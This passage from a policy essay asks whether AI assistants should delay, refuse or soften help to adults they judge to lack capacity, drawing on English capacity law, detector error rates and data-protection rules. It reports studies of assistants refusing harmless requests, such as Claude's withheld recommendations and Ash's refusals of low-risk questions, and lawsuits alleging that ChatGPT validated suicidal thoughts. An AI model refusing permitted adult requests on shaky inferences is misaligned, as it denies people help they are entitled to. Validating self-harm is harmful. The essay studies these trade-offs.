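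A judgment about twin sisters, PK and MK, supports this view. Judge Burrows held that their care placement did not confine them, so the protections for people deprived of liberty did not apply. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Article 8 protections after AGNI* (2026) reports that a barrister, Ms Kelly, argued that the sisters still needed an independent safeguard under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life, because otherwise the council that imposed the restrictions would be the only judge of whether they remained proportionate.

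Burrows rejected the part of the argument that called for someone independent of the state. Article 8 does not expressly require a court, and English law already obliges councils to review care plans, involve the person, investigate suspected abuse and provide an advocate for some people who would struggle to take part. He distinguished an Armenian case in which a man had lost all his legal capacity without adequate review. He accepted lighter oversight for lesser restrictions because Parliament had already created a legal framework for them. The company behind an assistant has no comparable duty to review how it treats the woman or to find her an advocate.

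This reply is weak for the lightest steps, such as asking a user whether she has slept. Friends ask each other that, and nobody thinks a court must be able to review the question. The reply is strong for delays and anything heavier, where the user loses something because of what the assistant believes about her. A company could give a person the power to reverse mistakes in its assistant's quick judgments, but then the light safeguard would again depend on a heavier one.

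The human arrangement may also work less well than the reply suggests. Many people with dementia will never challenge a carer, and even KK, who had lawyers, waited about ten months for the court's judgment. Carers' everyday decisions about capacity usually leave no record, so nobody can count how many are wrong. These informal decisions are lawful and probably unavoidable, but that is weak evidence that they are accurate.

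### Small restrictions that add up

The care worker's judgment about a bath applies only to that bath, but an assistant's judgment may affect later chats if the provider stores it. Each later reply may then be only slightly more guarded, and a safeguard that involves reviewing one reply at a time will not reveal anything worth correcting.

Human findings can spread in a similar way. Ruck Keene and colleagues note that once staff have found that a person lacks capacity in one area, they may find it harder to justify concluding that there is no reason to doubt it in a related one. The Code offers a partial remedy in its invented case of Margaret, a nursing home resident whose doctor has assessed her as unable to consent to most of her care plan. Nurses and therapists may rely on that assessment, but each must still explain what they are doing and check whether she can consent this time. If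 they think she can, they must stop unless she agrees.

Suppose a provider kept notes about money that worked like ChatGPT's safety summaries. Over the next two months, the woman might ask for help with a loan application, a lease and a tax return, and get a vaguer answer each time. Together, these replies would treat her as someone who cannot manage money, which is close to the judgment by status that Parliament rejected. English courts consider restrictions together when they decide whether someone is deprived of liberty, under the test the Supreme Court adopted in June 2026. A provider could do the same by treating any stored flag as a change to the account, and the woman would then get notice of the flag, a reason and an expiry date.

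Ruck Keene and colleagues advise that care homes need not repeat an assessment merely because time has passed, and a company might cite this against the expiry date. But their advice concerns a conclusion that somebody reached after talking to the person and wrote down with reasons, and they tell staff to look again if the person's condition changes. A provider that had only a message sent at 3 a.m. would not know that the woman had gone back on lithium and was sleeping through the night.

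## The view that accuracy and results matter more than procedure

People who care mainly about results judge every safeguard by whether it prevents mistakes and harm. An expiry date on a stored flag, for example, is useful because it stops a provider from treating the woman as manic after she has recovered. A written reason, a second opinion or an appeal that prevents neither mistakes nor harm is, to them, a waste of time. They may accept that people value being heard for its own sake, but they care much more about whether the judgment was right and whether the person ended up better off.

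Supporters of this view also point out that the human system is slow and patchy. KK waited about ten months for a judge to find that she could decide where to live. An assistant responds within seconds at any hour, and may have information that the user has given nobody else. Few patients would choose a less accurate blood test because the laboratory handled complaints better. On this view, an assistant that recognised danger earlier than clinicians do, and with fewer mistakes, would have the better claim to act, whatever its procedures.

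This argument depends on evidence about error rates, which is incomplete for human safeguards and for assistants.

### How well the human safeguards work

Some of the fullest English figures concern DoLS, the scheme in which outside assessors examine an adult's confinement. According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards, England, 2024 to 2025*, councils received 364,900 applications in the year to March 2025, up from 195,840 in 2015–16 and about 13,700 in the year before the 2014 *Cheshire West* ruling.

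Councils completed 353,935 applications during the year, but they closed 178,140 of these (50.3%) without any assessment. Some of the people in those cases had probably gone home, moved or died before an assessor could visit. Assessors finished all the assessments in 45.1% of completed applications and only some in the other 4.6%. Another 118,850 applications were still open at the end of the year.

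Councils met the 21-day limit in 21.1% of the 149,755 standard applications they completed. Completed applications, including urgent ones, took 126 days on average, though a few very old cases may have raised that figure above the typical wait. Even so, 58% of applications came with an urgent authorisation, which lasts at most 14 days, so a resident could easily spend months confined without valid authorisation.

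Assessors rarely stop a confinement. Councils refused 3,975 of the 159,665 applications that they fully assessed, or 2.5%. The rate may be low because care homes apply only in clear cases, or because assessors agree with them too readily. The refusals also include people who died or whose circumstances changed, so the share refused because they failed an assessment is probably smaller. But the refusal rate does not include the shorter periods and extra conditions that assessors recommend.

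The DoLS figures measure volume, delay and outcome, but not accuracy. Measuring accuracy would require reassessing a sample of residents and comparing the results. The Ministry of Justice's separate count of court challenges is no better as a measure of error, because a small number could mean that residents agree with their placements or that they do not know how to object.

Older reviews looked at quality more directly. In 2014, a House of Lords committee reviewed the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* and concluded that many professionals did not understand it, that paternalism in health care and fear of risk in social care had held it back, and that care providers often failed to use the Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards (DoLS) when they should have. The committee relied on evidence from witnesses, so it could describe common failures but not measure how often they occurred.

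For a study published in 2007, the psychologist Jennifer Moye and colleagues read nearly 300 guardianship files from Massachusetts, Pennsylvania and Colorado to assess the written clinical evidence that judges received. The evidence seldom covered the person's values and wishes, and much of the handwriting in the Massachusetts files was illegible. The evidence was best in Colorado, which had reformed its guardianship law the most.

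A defender of procedure could say that these failures are a reason to hire more assessors. People who care about results can reasonably reply that a safeguard that never reaches a resident prevents no mistakes, and that it is fair to compare assistants with the human system as it operates. But the failures mostly show that people go without safeguards, not that safeguards do not work. If anything, the Colorado files suggest that stricter rules produce better evidence, although the three states may have differed in other ways.

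### Danger that nobody else knew about

The best argument for letting assistants act early is that some people confide only in them. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst who died by suicide in February 2025. Her parents knew that she was anxious and sleeping badly. Neither her therapist nor her closest friend knew that she was suicidal. Months later, the friend found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation on Rottenberg's laptop with a ChatGPT "therapist" that Rottenberg called Harry.

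A court or a second psychiatrist could not have helped, because nobody had told them anything. This is a weakness in the human safeguards, which begin only when somebody raises a doubt. But the case is not evidence that refusing to talk to her would have helped. ChatGPT had recommended the 988 crisis line, and NPR could not establish whether she contacted it. Her mother, Laura Reiley, believes that the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people. A better result would have required both a correct judgment about her state and a way of getting her to a trained person.

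Reiley and her husband decided not to sue, but other families have. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* lists several cases against OpenAI, including one by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT validated his most self-destructive thoughts. OpenAI denied responsibility and blamed his misuse of the product. The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026) reports that a Canadian mother sued in June 2026 over her daughter's death.

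In October 2026 the campaign group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more lawsuits against OpenAI, one over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old Lebanese boy. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports his parents' claims that he asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days before he died, and that OpenAI could have flagged the conversation or restricted him but did neither.

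These suits combine two complaints that call for different remedies. One is that an assistant encouraged suicide, which a content rule can prevent. The other is that an assistant failed to intervene because it missed a judgment it should have made. The widow of a man killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University makes the second complaint when she claims that ChatGPT "defectively failed to connect the dots" about the accused gunman. Only the second complaint supports having assistants make judgments that restrict users. The claims of this kind are allegations, and some concern children, whom the law already protects more than adults.

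A licensed clinician who gave the kind of advice some chatbots have given would risk a malpractice suit, according to *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* (2026), an editorial in an American journal of psychiatry and law. Lawsuits can therefore push companies towards better results without any change in procedure. But they mainly reveal dangers that chatbots missed, since an adult who received a weaker business plan would seldom have a loss worth suing over.

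### What researchers have measured

Sharma and colleagues, who estimated severe vulnerability in about one conversation in 300, came close to measuring capacity on a large scale. They defined vulnerability as "a state of compromised capacity for full autonomy". A small version of Claude first discarded conversations that seemed irrelevant, leaving 110,233 of the 1.5 million. A larger version then rated each of these from none to severe. In a separate check, the first step discarded about 9% of the conversations that the full rating would have rated moderate or severe for vulnerability or a related factor, so the true rate may be slightly higher.

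The model was compared with only one person, who rated 50 conversations on seven scales, including vulnerability. Across the seven scales, the model gave the same rating as that person 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The 96% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because on a four-level scale, a program that always answered "mild" would come within one level of every rating except "severe".

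The definition of "severe" is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use such ratings to restrict people. The instructions to the model put any suicidal thought, active eating disorder or continuing physical abuse in the top category. These are good reasons for concern, but a woman who asks for help leaving a violent husband may be thinking clearly, and withholding help from her could be disastrous. Sharma and colleagues were looking for people an AI might easily influence, not people who lack capacity.

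Detectors of suicide risk have had more testing. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined Ash, a chatbot for mental health support. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing how a language model had rated them, and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. The model had flagged all six, plus five others.

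It was therefore right about 589 of the 594 harmless conversations, yet nearly half of its flags were wrong. Its specificity, the share of people without a problem whom a test correctly clears, was 99.2%. Its measured sensitivity, the share of people with the problem whom a test catches, was 100%, but with only six cases the true figure could be as low as 54%.

*An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) reports a sensitivity of 96.7% and a specificity of 97.8% for suicide, and 87.5% of the filter's flags were correct. That share is much higher than Ash's, even though the filter has lower specificity, because about one in seven of its test items concerned suicide, compared with only one in a hundred of the Ash conversations.

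*A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) finds little research on how well such tools predict what happens to people later or distinguish one condition from another, or on how much different models agree.

### Why most flags can be wrong

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The calculation below uses that percentage, and its other figures are assumptions.

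Suppose a million people use an assistant in a week and 1,500 of them are at risk. A detector with 90% sensitivity catches 1,350 of them and misses 150. If its specificity is 99%, it also flags 1% of the other 998,500 people, which is 9,985. Only about 12% of the 11,335 people it flags are at risk.

Now suppose a reviewer examines every flag and also has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. If her mistakes are independent of the detector's, she confirms 1,215 of the 1,350 correct flags and about 999 of the 9,985 wrong ones. The share of flags that are right rises to 55%. But she also clears 135 people who are at risk, so the number missed rises from 150 to 285.

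| | Detector alone | With an independent reviewer | With a reviewer who repeats the detector's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| At risk and flagged | 1,350 | 1,215 | 1,350 |
| Not at risk but flagged | 9,985 | 999 | 9,985 |
| At risk but missed | 150 | 285 | 150 |
| Share of flags that are right | 12% | 55% | 12% |

The last column applies to a reviewer who sees what the detector saw and draws the same conclusion, like a second doctor who reads only the first doctor's notes. Real reviewers fall in between. One who kept every correct flag but caught only half of the wrong ones would raise the share of flags that are correct to about 21%.

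The Ash audit includes a case of independent review. In a batch of 10,000 conversations, the language model flagged 276 that the chatbot's safety filter had passed. Clinicians read them and found no suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 231. The researchers had set the model to be very sensitive, and a stricter setting produced a smaller share of false alarms in a later batch.

The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on the assumed figures. A detector with 99% specificity would flag about 1% of users even if nobody were at risk, so OpenAI could hardly have reached its 0.15% estimate by counting such a detector's flags. Presumably its methods are more specific, or it corrects for the errors. Before anyone reviewed them, 57% of flags would be correct with 99.9% specificity, but only about 6% with the figures from the *Safety Filter* test. In a footnote, OpenAI compares the problem to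 testing for a rare disease and accepts some false positives in order to catch enough real cases.

Suicide risk also differs from incapacity, and a person may have one without the other. Someone with suicidal thoughts may be able to choose a mortgage, for example. OpenAI's estimate for possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.07% of weekly users, is closer to the woman's case. With the same assumed detector, about 6% of flags would correctly identify signs of illness. In *SB*, everyone accepted the diagnosis and the judge still found that the woman could decide, so an even smaller share of flags would identify someone unable to make the decision in question.

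### When a second look is worth it

On a strict results view, the reviewer does not always improve matters. She spares about 8,986 people a mistaken flag but misses 135 who needed help, or roughly 67 mistaken flags avoided for each person missed. If a flag triggers a helpline banner beside a full answer, most people would accept 67 unnecessary banners to reach one more person at risk of suicide, so the banner should appear without waiting for a reviewer. If a flag triggers a police visit, 67 needless visits are much harder to justify.

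A results view also supports something like the sliding scale of safeguards, because the value of a check depends on how much a wrong flag would harm the person. The woman could lose a business partnership to a wrong flag, or her savings to a missed one. Neither is as bad as a death, so the case for acting first and checking later is weaker than it is for suicide.

Review would also take a lot of labor. If the assumed detector ran every week on all of OpenAI's 900 million users, a company figure cited by NPR, it would produce about 10 million flags. At ten minutes each, reading them would take 1.7 million hours, or full-time work for more than 42,000 people. A company could not staff this with clinicians, and a rushed reviewer would probably repeat the detector's errors.

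Asking the user a question takes much less work than a review. Her answer also adds new evidence, which a reviewer cannot get by rereading the message the detector flagged.

### Which results count

To compare results, somebody has to decide what a good result is. Lee (2026), in *Adaptive Capitulation*, sent scripted conversations to three commercial models in March 2026. In one script, a 30-year-old who has had a terrible day and just heard a hurtful remark about age asks which luxury item would make them look impressive. In other versions, the user asks how to meet somebody famous, or about slimming drugs and cosmetic surgery.

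Claude did not recommend or endorse what the user wanted in any of its 300 sessions, while GPT did so in 91% of its sessions and Grok in 99%. Claude often asked several questions at once about the user's feelings and friends instead. If the aim is to avoid feeding an unhappy person's belief that a handbag will bring respect, Claude succeeded in every session. But adults often buy handbags to cheer themselves up, and the user had asked only for a recommendation.

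Lee sees drawbacks in both responses, since refusing reduces the user's autonomy and recommending may reinforce the belief. The experiment did not include a cheerful user with the same request, so it cannot show whether Claude withheld the recommendation because of the user's distress. Each script ran 100 times at a setting that keeps variation low, so the percentages describe how three models handle three scripts, not how they treat users in general.

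Ash produced harmful content in 6.2% of its responses on suicide, eating disorders and drugs, against 18% to 52% for six general-purpose models. But the researchers also used 30 questions about suicide that clinicians had graded by risk. On those with very low risk, three versions of GPT-5 answered directly every time, while Ash did so about 5% of the time. Counting only harmful answers makes Ash look much safer, but it leaves out the refusals of harmless questions that make Ash look much less useful.

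Even the suicide figures don't directly measure what happens to people. Stamatis and colleagues counted a conversation as a success if Ash gave the user crisis resources. The safety filter missed 80 cases that clinicians later confirmed, and Ash met this standard in 77 of them. In one of the three failures, Ash calmed a user who wanted to cut herself but didn't mention a hotline. She wrote afterwards that she felt much better and the urge had gone. She may have been right, or she may also have needed a hotline, but the conversation would have counted as a failure either way.

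Restricting a user can itself cause harm. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025), clinicians judged that an open-source model nearly always expressed sympathy and suggested some kind of help, but was unlikely to invite the person to keep talking. The researchers list a chatbot's sudden withdrawal from a conversation as a possible hazard, along with encouraging suicide or reinforcing delusions. An assistant could correctly identify a distressed user and still make things worse by ending the conversation.

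Leaving people alone can also harm them. Sharma and colleagues found signs in 0.048% of conversations that a user had taken on a false belief from the assistant or become more convinced of one, and some of these users had acted on the belief. An assistant that tells a manic woman that her plan is brilliant may do more harm than one that refuses to write it. A company should compare refusing with writing the complete plan and adding an honest warning. It could give each response to half of the users in her position and ask them a month later how things had gone. None of these studies ran a test like this.

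### Mistakes that only a procedure finds

Judging by results requires a reliable way to tell which judgments were right. A blood test for cancer can be checked by removing the tumour and examining it, but there is no such check for capacity. Whether the woman loses her savings or her business thrives does not prove whether she was able to decide, since the law protects unwise choices. The only way to check the assistant's judgment of her is to carry out a careful assessment and compare the two, so the assistant's accuracy means agreement with a good procedure.

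This is the most serious difficulty for the view. KK's case shows what can go wrong if the comparison is poor. A researcher who had used the professionals' unanimous opinion as the correct answer would have given full marks to a program that agreed with it, and would have missed the error, which came to light only in court.

Experts' opinions of transcripts are even less reliable when the question is hard. In a study by Stamatis and colleagues, clinicians agreed in 97% of cases about whether a conversation mentioned suicide or self-harm. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether its models' replies to distressed users were good, they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. Judging from a transcript whether someone can weigh a financial risk is probably more like the second task.

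People who care about results can accept this and still doubt that appeals would solve the problem. Appeals reveal only the mistakes that somebody complains about, and confused or frightened people complain least. A random audit would be fairer. A provider could pick a few hundred users whom its assistant restricted, tell them what happened, ask about their plans and have a clinician assess those who agreed. It could also check a sample of users whom the assistant left alone. This would give an error rate, which neither the DoLS statistics nor the Court of Protection's judgments can provide.

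The audit is a good idea, but it requires much of the procedure that supporters of this view hoped to avoid. The auditors need a record of why the assistant restricted each person. The users have to know about the restriction and give their side, and the clinician has to be independent of the company. An audit also helps future users more than the woman, because her deadline will have passed by the time the auditors find the mistake.

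A company cannot defend its restrictions by their results until it has measured those results. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that replies falling short of its own guidelines had become 65% to 80% less common in three kinds of sensitive conversation. It did not report how often ChatGPT wrongly treated an adult as being in danger, or what those adults did next.

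## The view that assistants should have equivalent safeguards

An audit that could measure those results would need records, notice to the users concerned and clinicians who don't work for the company. People who hold the most demanding view want providers to build such checks for every adult whom an assistant restricts because of what it infers about their state. They want providers to match what the human safeguards achieve without copying the Court of Protection. The aim is contestability, which means that users can in practice learn of a judgment about themselves, challenge it, take it to somebody else and have it changed. They also want someone to be liable if the judgment was wrong.

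### Citron's case for redesigning the checks

The argument is older than chat assistants. Danielle Keats Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) described how American government agencies had let software decide who received welfare, who could board a plane and who owed child support. In Colorado, a programming error imposed income and asset limits on breast cancer patients in Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes. The limits broke federal and state law. The system kept no log of the facts and rules behind each decision, so a patient who lost her cover had no way to find out why.

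Citron wanted every such system to keep an audit trail, because an agency with no record of its reasons cannot give them to anyone. She also worried that appeal hearings might repeat the first mistake, because officials tend to trust a computer's answer, a habit known as automation bias. She proposed training officials to expect errors and requiring them to explain in detail how far they had relied on the computer.

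Her point about cost changes the result of the *Mathews* test. Judges who weighed the high cost of investigating a computer program against one claimant's interest would rarely order an investigation. But an agency pays for the investigation once, and it may reveal an error that affects thousands of people. If an assistant treats every mention of lithium as a sign of mania, one woman's complaint could lead to better answers for many other people.

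Citron's article also argues that agencies should not automate decisions that call for discretion, such as those in which people can plead special circumstances. Deciding whether a woman can weigh a financial risk is that kind of decision. On a strict reading, then, assistants should not make judgments that restrict people at all, even with procedural safeguards.

She objected to software that fixed the outcome for each set of facts in advance. A language model can respond to circumstances that nobody anticipated, so her objection has lost some of its force. But an audit trail has become harder to build, because the model may not be following any written rule that a provider could log. The model can explain its refusal, but the explanation may not match the actual cause. A provider could check by rerunning the conversation several times without the sentence about lithium. If the assistant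 then usually writes the plan, that sentence contributed to the refusal, even if the explanation did not mention it.

Citron's original argument relied on duties that the US Constitution places on government. Citron and Pasquale (2014), in *The Scored Society*, extended it to scoring systems more broadly. They argued that people whom a score misclassifies should have a real chance to challenge the decision, and that regulators should be able to test the systems. An assistant's judgment that a user seems unwell is much like a bad score, but the user is less likely to learn of it than someone whom a bank turns down.

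### Notice and a record the user can read

The easiest safeguard to add is a sentence in the reply that states what the assistant left out, why, and how the user can object. It need not include a diagnosis. Xu and colleagues propose a rule of minimal inference, under which an assistant infers only what it needs for its reply. It can infer that agreeing with someone's persecution story would be unsafe without inferring that the person is psychotic. A notice to the woman with the savings plan could therefore cite her statements that she had hardly slept and wanted to move her savings this week, without mentioning mania. A statement about her sleep is easier for her to dispute than a label, and less insulting.

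Xu and colleagues also want a user's account of her own situation to count as evidence, not as a symptom. Without that rule, notice would be of little use.

OpenAI promises less than this. Its *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says the company "may notify" users of enforcement action, with details and reasons, and "may reassess" if they appeal. The examples it gives include warnings, limits on sharing and closed accounts, but not softened answers or changes of model.

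The main drawback of notice is that it can upset people. Detailed reasons also help anyone who wants to get round a restriction, so a provider may have to describe some triggers only in general terms.

A single notice gets lost in a long chat, so users also need a settings page that lists each restriction, with its date, the words that prompted it, what the assistant withheld and when the restriction ends. Most of the expense is in building the page, as Citron observed of audit trails, which cost money to develop but little to run. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) again gives missing audit trails as a reason people found automated benefit decisions hard to challenge, so some agencies did not build them unprompted.

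The conflict with privacy is more serious. A list of the nights when a woman seemed unwell is sensitive, and a controlling husband could read it on her laptop. Xu and colleagues want assessments to expire with the situation that prompted them, because a system that stores its classification turns a passing state into a label. A record that outlasts the assessment seems to do the same.

A provider could satisfy both demands by recording the event but not the classification. The entry would state when and why the assistant held back part of an answer. The assistant would not read the entry in later chats, and the provider would delete it after 30 days unless the user disputed it. She could also hide the page behind a second password.

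### Information chosen in advance

An assistant normally has no relatives or old records to consult, and it should not seek them out. Erickson would let an assistant disclose information to third parties only with the user's explicit permission, except in extraordinary circumstances such as criminal investigations.

Users could supply some of this information while they are well. ChatGPT's Trusted Contact already lets them name a person for one kind of emergency. A broader setting could let the woman write that she has bipolar disorder, that lost sleep is her first warning sign, and that if she reports losing sleep, she wants the assistant to wait a day before helping with large payments. She could also let the assistant ask her sister one question, such as whether the business is a long-standing plan. Another user might write that he works night shifts and does not want comments about his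 sleep.

Few people would fill in such a form, so it can only supplement the other safeguards. A change of mind would also be hard to interpret. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, someone who refuses a treatment in advance can withdraw the refusal at any time while they have capacity. But if the woman deletes her instruction at 3 a.m., the assistant cannot know whether she has reconsidered or is becoming ill.

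Britain's GAMSTOP scheme is a partial model. It lets people bar themselves from online betting for six months, one year or five years, and they cannot cancel early. A user could likewise agree that deleting the instruction takes effect only after 24 hours. Her own choice of a short, fixed delay is a far better basis for holding her up than an inference from one message.

### Human review and appeal

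In a review, someone looks at the restriction again. An appeal also requires that this person can overturn the restriction and did not make the original judgment. A provider could combine the two for small restrictions and keep a separate appeal for closed accounts and lasting changes.

Reviewing every restriction would be expensive, but reviewing only those that users dispute might not be. Suppose, for illustration, that an assistant delays or refuses help to 100,000 adults a week because of their apparent state, that 5% object, and that each review takes ten minutes. Reviewing the disputed cases would take about 830 hours a week, or 21 full-time staff, while reviewing all 100,000 would take about 420 staff. A provider would also have to review a random sample of cases in which nobody complained.

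In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, the researcher Nicholas Jacobson says the main drawback of human oversight is the cost of maintaining it. He still thinks chatbots that treat diagnosed conditions need it for now, and people monitored the trial of his own chatbot, Therabot. The psychiatrist Daniel Barron would set the level of oversight task by task, leaving standard information about sleep to software and requiring substantial human oversight of definitive diagnoses. Both were writing about mental health care, not general assistants, but Barron's approach fits the idea that greater restrictions should require stronger safeguards.

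Review also takes the user's time and reduces her privacy. A stranger has to read a conversation that she may have had with an assistant because no person would see it. The user should therefore be able to choose which part to send, even though a reviewer who sees less will make more mistakes.

The reviewer should read the woman's objection before the assistant's reasons, and then explain in writing whether the decision relied on those reasons. This adapts Citron's remedy for automation bias. It would add a few minutes to each case, but without it a provider might pay for thousands of reviews that only repeat the model's conclusions.

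### Outside audit and a liable person

Citron proposed that independent experts write test cases, with the right outcomes decided beforehand, and that agencies run them before a launch and after every policy change. Clinicians could write such cases for an assistant. In one, a nurse who works night shifts wants help moving her savings. In another, a man with the same request says he has stopped sleeping because he no longer needs to. The testers would check whether the assistant asks either of them a question, and whether it helps the nurse.

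Testing with invented cases means nobody has to read a real user's chats. But a company can train its model to pass such tests, so Citron raised the possibility of keeping test protocols secret and wanted their contents to keep changing. These tests also can't measure what happened to real people. The psychiatrist and anthropologist Arthur Kleinman, in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' collection, insists that human experts outside the AI system should assess its outcomes. That requires following up real users, with their consent.

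The last safeguard is someone who is accountable for mistakes. Because a model cannot pay damages or lose a licence, Erickson places this duty on the companies that design and deploy the assistant. In a workable version, a named senior employee would approve the rules for restricting adults, and the company would pay a fixed sum for any restriction it could not justify.

A company that can be sued for misjudging users may stop judging them and refuse risky financial requests from everyone, which would not help the woman and would leave many other people worse off. One remedy would be to give a company protection like a carer's under section 5 of the 2005 Act if it asked a relevant question, gave notice and offered a review. The company would still be liable for carelessness, but not for every honest mistake.

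### Data protection law

Some of these safeguards already exist in law. Under Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a "similarly significant" way. The right has exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person put their point of view, obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

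The Court of Justice of the European Union read "decision" broadly in the *SCHUFA* case in 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself a decision if the lender drew strongly on it. A company that makes assistants would therefore struggle to argue that its classifier only labels users while a separate model decides what to write.

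The harder question is whether a restricted chat affects anyone significantly. European data protection authorities consider whether a decision seriously affects a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, whether the effect lasts, and whether it excludes people. Refusing to write one business plan probably doesn't meet this standard. Closing an account that held months of work, reporting the user to the police, or storing a flag that weakened every answer about money would be more likely to meet it.

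In 2024 an Amsterdam court considered a restriction somewhat like a softened answer. The social network X had quietly made the account of Danny Mekić, a Dutch user, harder to find. The court held that this affected him significantly enough for Article 22 to apply. The case suggests that a hidden restriction can qualify, though the woman would have lost a private document rather than part of a public audience, as Mekić did.

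The United Kingdom's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22. Companies may now make most significant automated decisions without fitting one of the old exceptions, provided they tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use health data and other sensitive information. Those limits could matter to the woman, because an inference that she has bipolar disorder concerns her health. But the British rules still cover only significant decisions, so she would have to show that losing the plan seriously affected her.

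### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) comes closer to the procedure that supporters of this view want. Under Article 17, a company that stores users' content must give specific reasons when it restricts that content or suspends an account, and state whether it used automated means. Article 20 requires online platforms to run a free complaints system that does not rely solely on automation. Article 21 lets users take disputes to an independent body.

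These rules don't cover the woman's case. Articles 20 and 21 cover platforms that spread users' content to the public, but she was writing in a private chat. Article 17 applies when a company acts because a user's content is illegal or breaks its terms, and mentioning lithium is neither illegal nor a breach of terms. So a user may have a right to reasons if OpenAI closes their account for threatening violence, but has no such right if they get a weaker answer because they seem ill.

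OpenAI accepts that the DSA covers at least part of its business. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists ChatGPT among the services covered and tells users that they may challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20, without specifying which ones. According to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, European users can contact the company through an AI chat interface or by phone.

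The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) reports that the services designated that day must undergo independent audits and assess their effects on users' mental and physical wellbeing every year. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) expect these duties to apply from January 2027. They note that the Commission did not designate the chat function separately, but think OpenAI may have to assess it as a related system. If they are right, outside auditors could examine how ChatGPT treats distressed users in general, but the audits would not give an individual user a way to dispute her own case.

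### Laws that order intervention

American states have been more concerned with making chatbots intervene. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems able to meet a user's social needs across repeated conversations. Operators must have a protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm that includes referring users to crisis services. From July 2027 they must report each year how many referrals they made. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

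New York's law on AI companions, which took effect in November 2025, requires operators to detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer users to crisis services. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

Neither law gives users a way to contest the judgment that they are at risk. Users hardly need one if the only result is a helpline number beside a full answer. But an operator can be penalised for failing to act but not for intervening needlessly, and California's annual count of referrals will not show how many were mistaken. A cautious operator could lawfully go much further than a referral, and the user would have no new right to object.

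China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft that regulators published in December 2025 went further than either American law. It required providers to assess users' emotions and dependence on the service, and to intervene if they found extreme emotion or addiction. If a user explicitly proposed suicide or self-harm, a human had to take over the conversation and notify a guardian or emergency contact.

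The draft did require an appeals channel for people whom a provider switched to the settings for minors because it suspected they were under age. It had no similar appeal for adults who disputed an assessment of their emotions. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require a general complaints channel, but a person can hardly complain about an assessment nobody has told her about.

### The 3 a.m. request with a proportionate process

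The assistant asks the woman what she would live on if the business failed and why the money has to move this week. If she answers that her job lasts until June and the partner will lose a lease on Friday, it writes everything she asked for and adds a short warning. It has restricted nothing, so it has no restriction to record.

Suppose instead she replies that money no longer matters and the questions are an insult. She may be manic, or only tired and annoyed. The assistant writes the plan but withholds the transfer instructions until noon. It tells her about the delay, cites what she wrote about her sleep and the money, and gives her a button to object. The restriction appears on a page only she can open.

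If she objects, a reviewer has until 9 a.m. to answer. The reviewer reads her objection first and can release the instructions at once. If nobody answers by then, she gets the instructions. The delay ends automatically at noon, and the provider can extend it only if a person writes down new reasons. Nobody calls her husband. These rules place the burden on the provider, in line with the presumption of capacity.

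If she had written an instruction while well asking for a full day's delay, the assistant could wait that long and offer to message her sister. When she asks two weeks later for help with a tax return, the assistant has no information about the episode and answers as it would for anyone.

The process will sometimes fail, because a woman who really is manic may still be manic at noon, and will then get the instructions. A clinician could arrange a proper assessment in those hours, but the assistant can only suggest that she call one. Extending the delay until she seems well would protect more people like her, but the provider would then be deciding, on evidence no court would accept, how long an adult must wait for help with her own money. The many users who were just tired need only answer two questions and wait a few hours.

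### An appeal run by the provider

Critics of this design can point out that the company still judges its own case, because it writes the rules and employs the reviewer. An appeal inside the company resembles the hospital reviewing its own decision to confine HL.

Unverified complaints from users show how account appeals could go wrong. According to *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, the company closed many accounts by mistake and later restored them, but not those of users who had already appealed and lost. The writer had appealed at once and received an automatic refusal. If this is accurate, appealing left people worse off than waiting. Another user complained in *Account Deactivated by Glitched Fraud System Post-Incident* that an "AI-assisted support" message had rejected an appeal without explanation.

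Users with a legal claim can take it outside the company. OpenAI's *Informal Dispute Resolutions* describes a 60-day period for settling the dispute, after which either side may start arbitration unless the user has opted out. An arbitrator is independent of OpenAI's staff, but few people would start a formal claim over an incomplete business plan.

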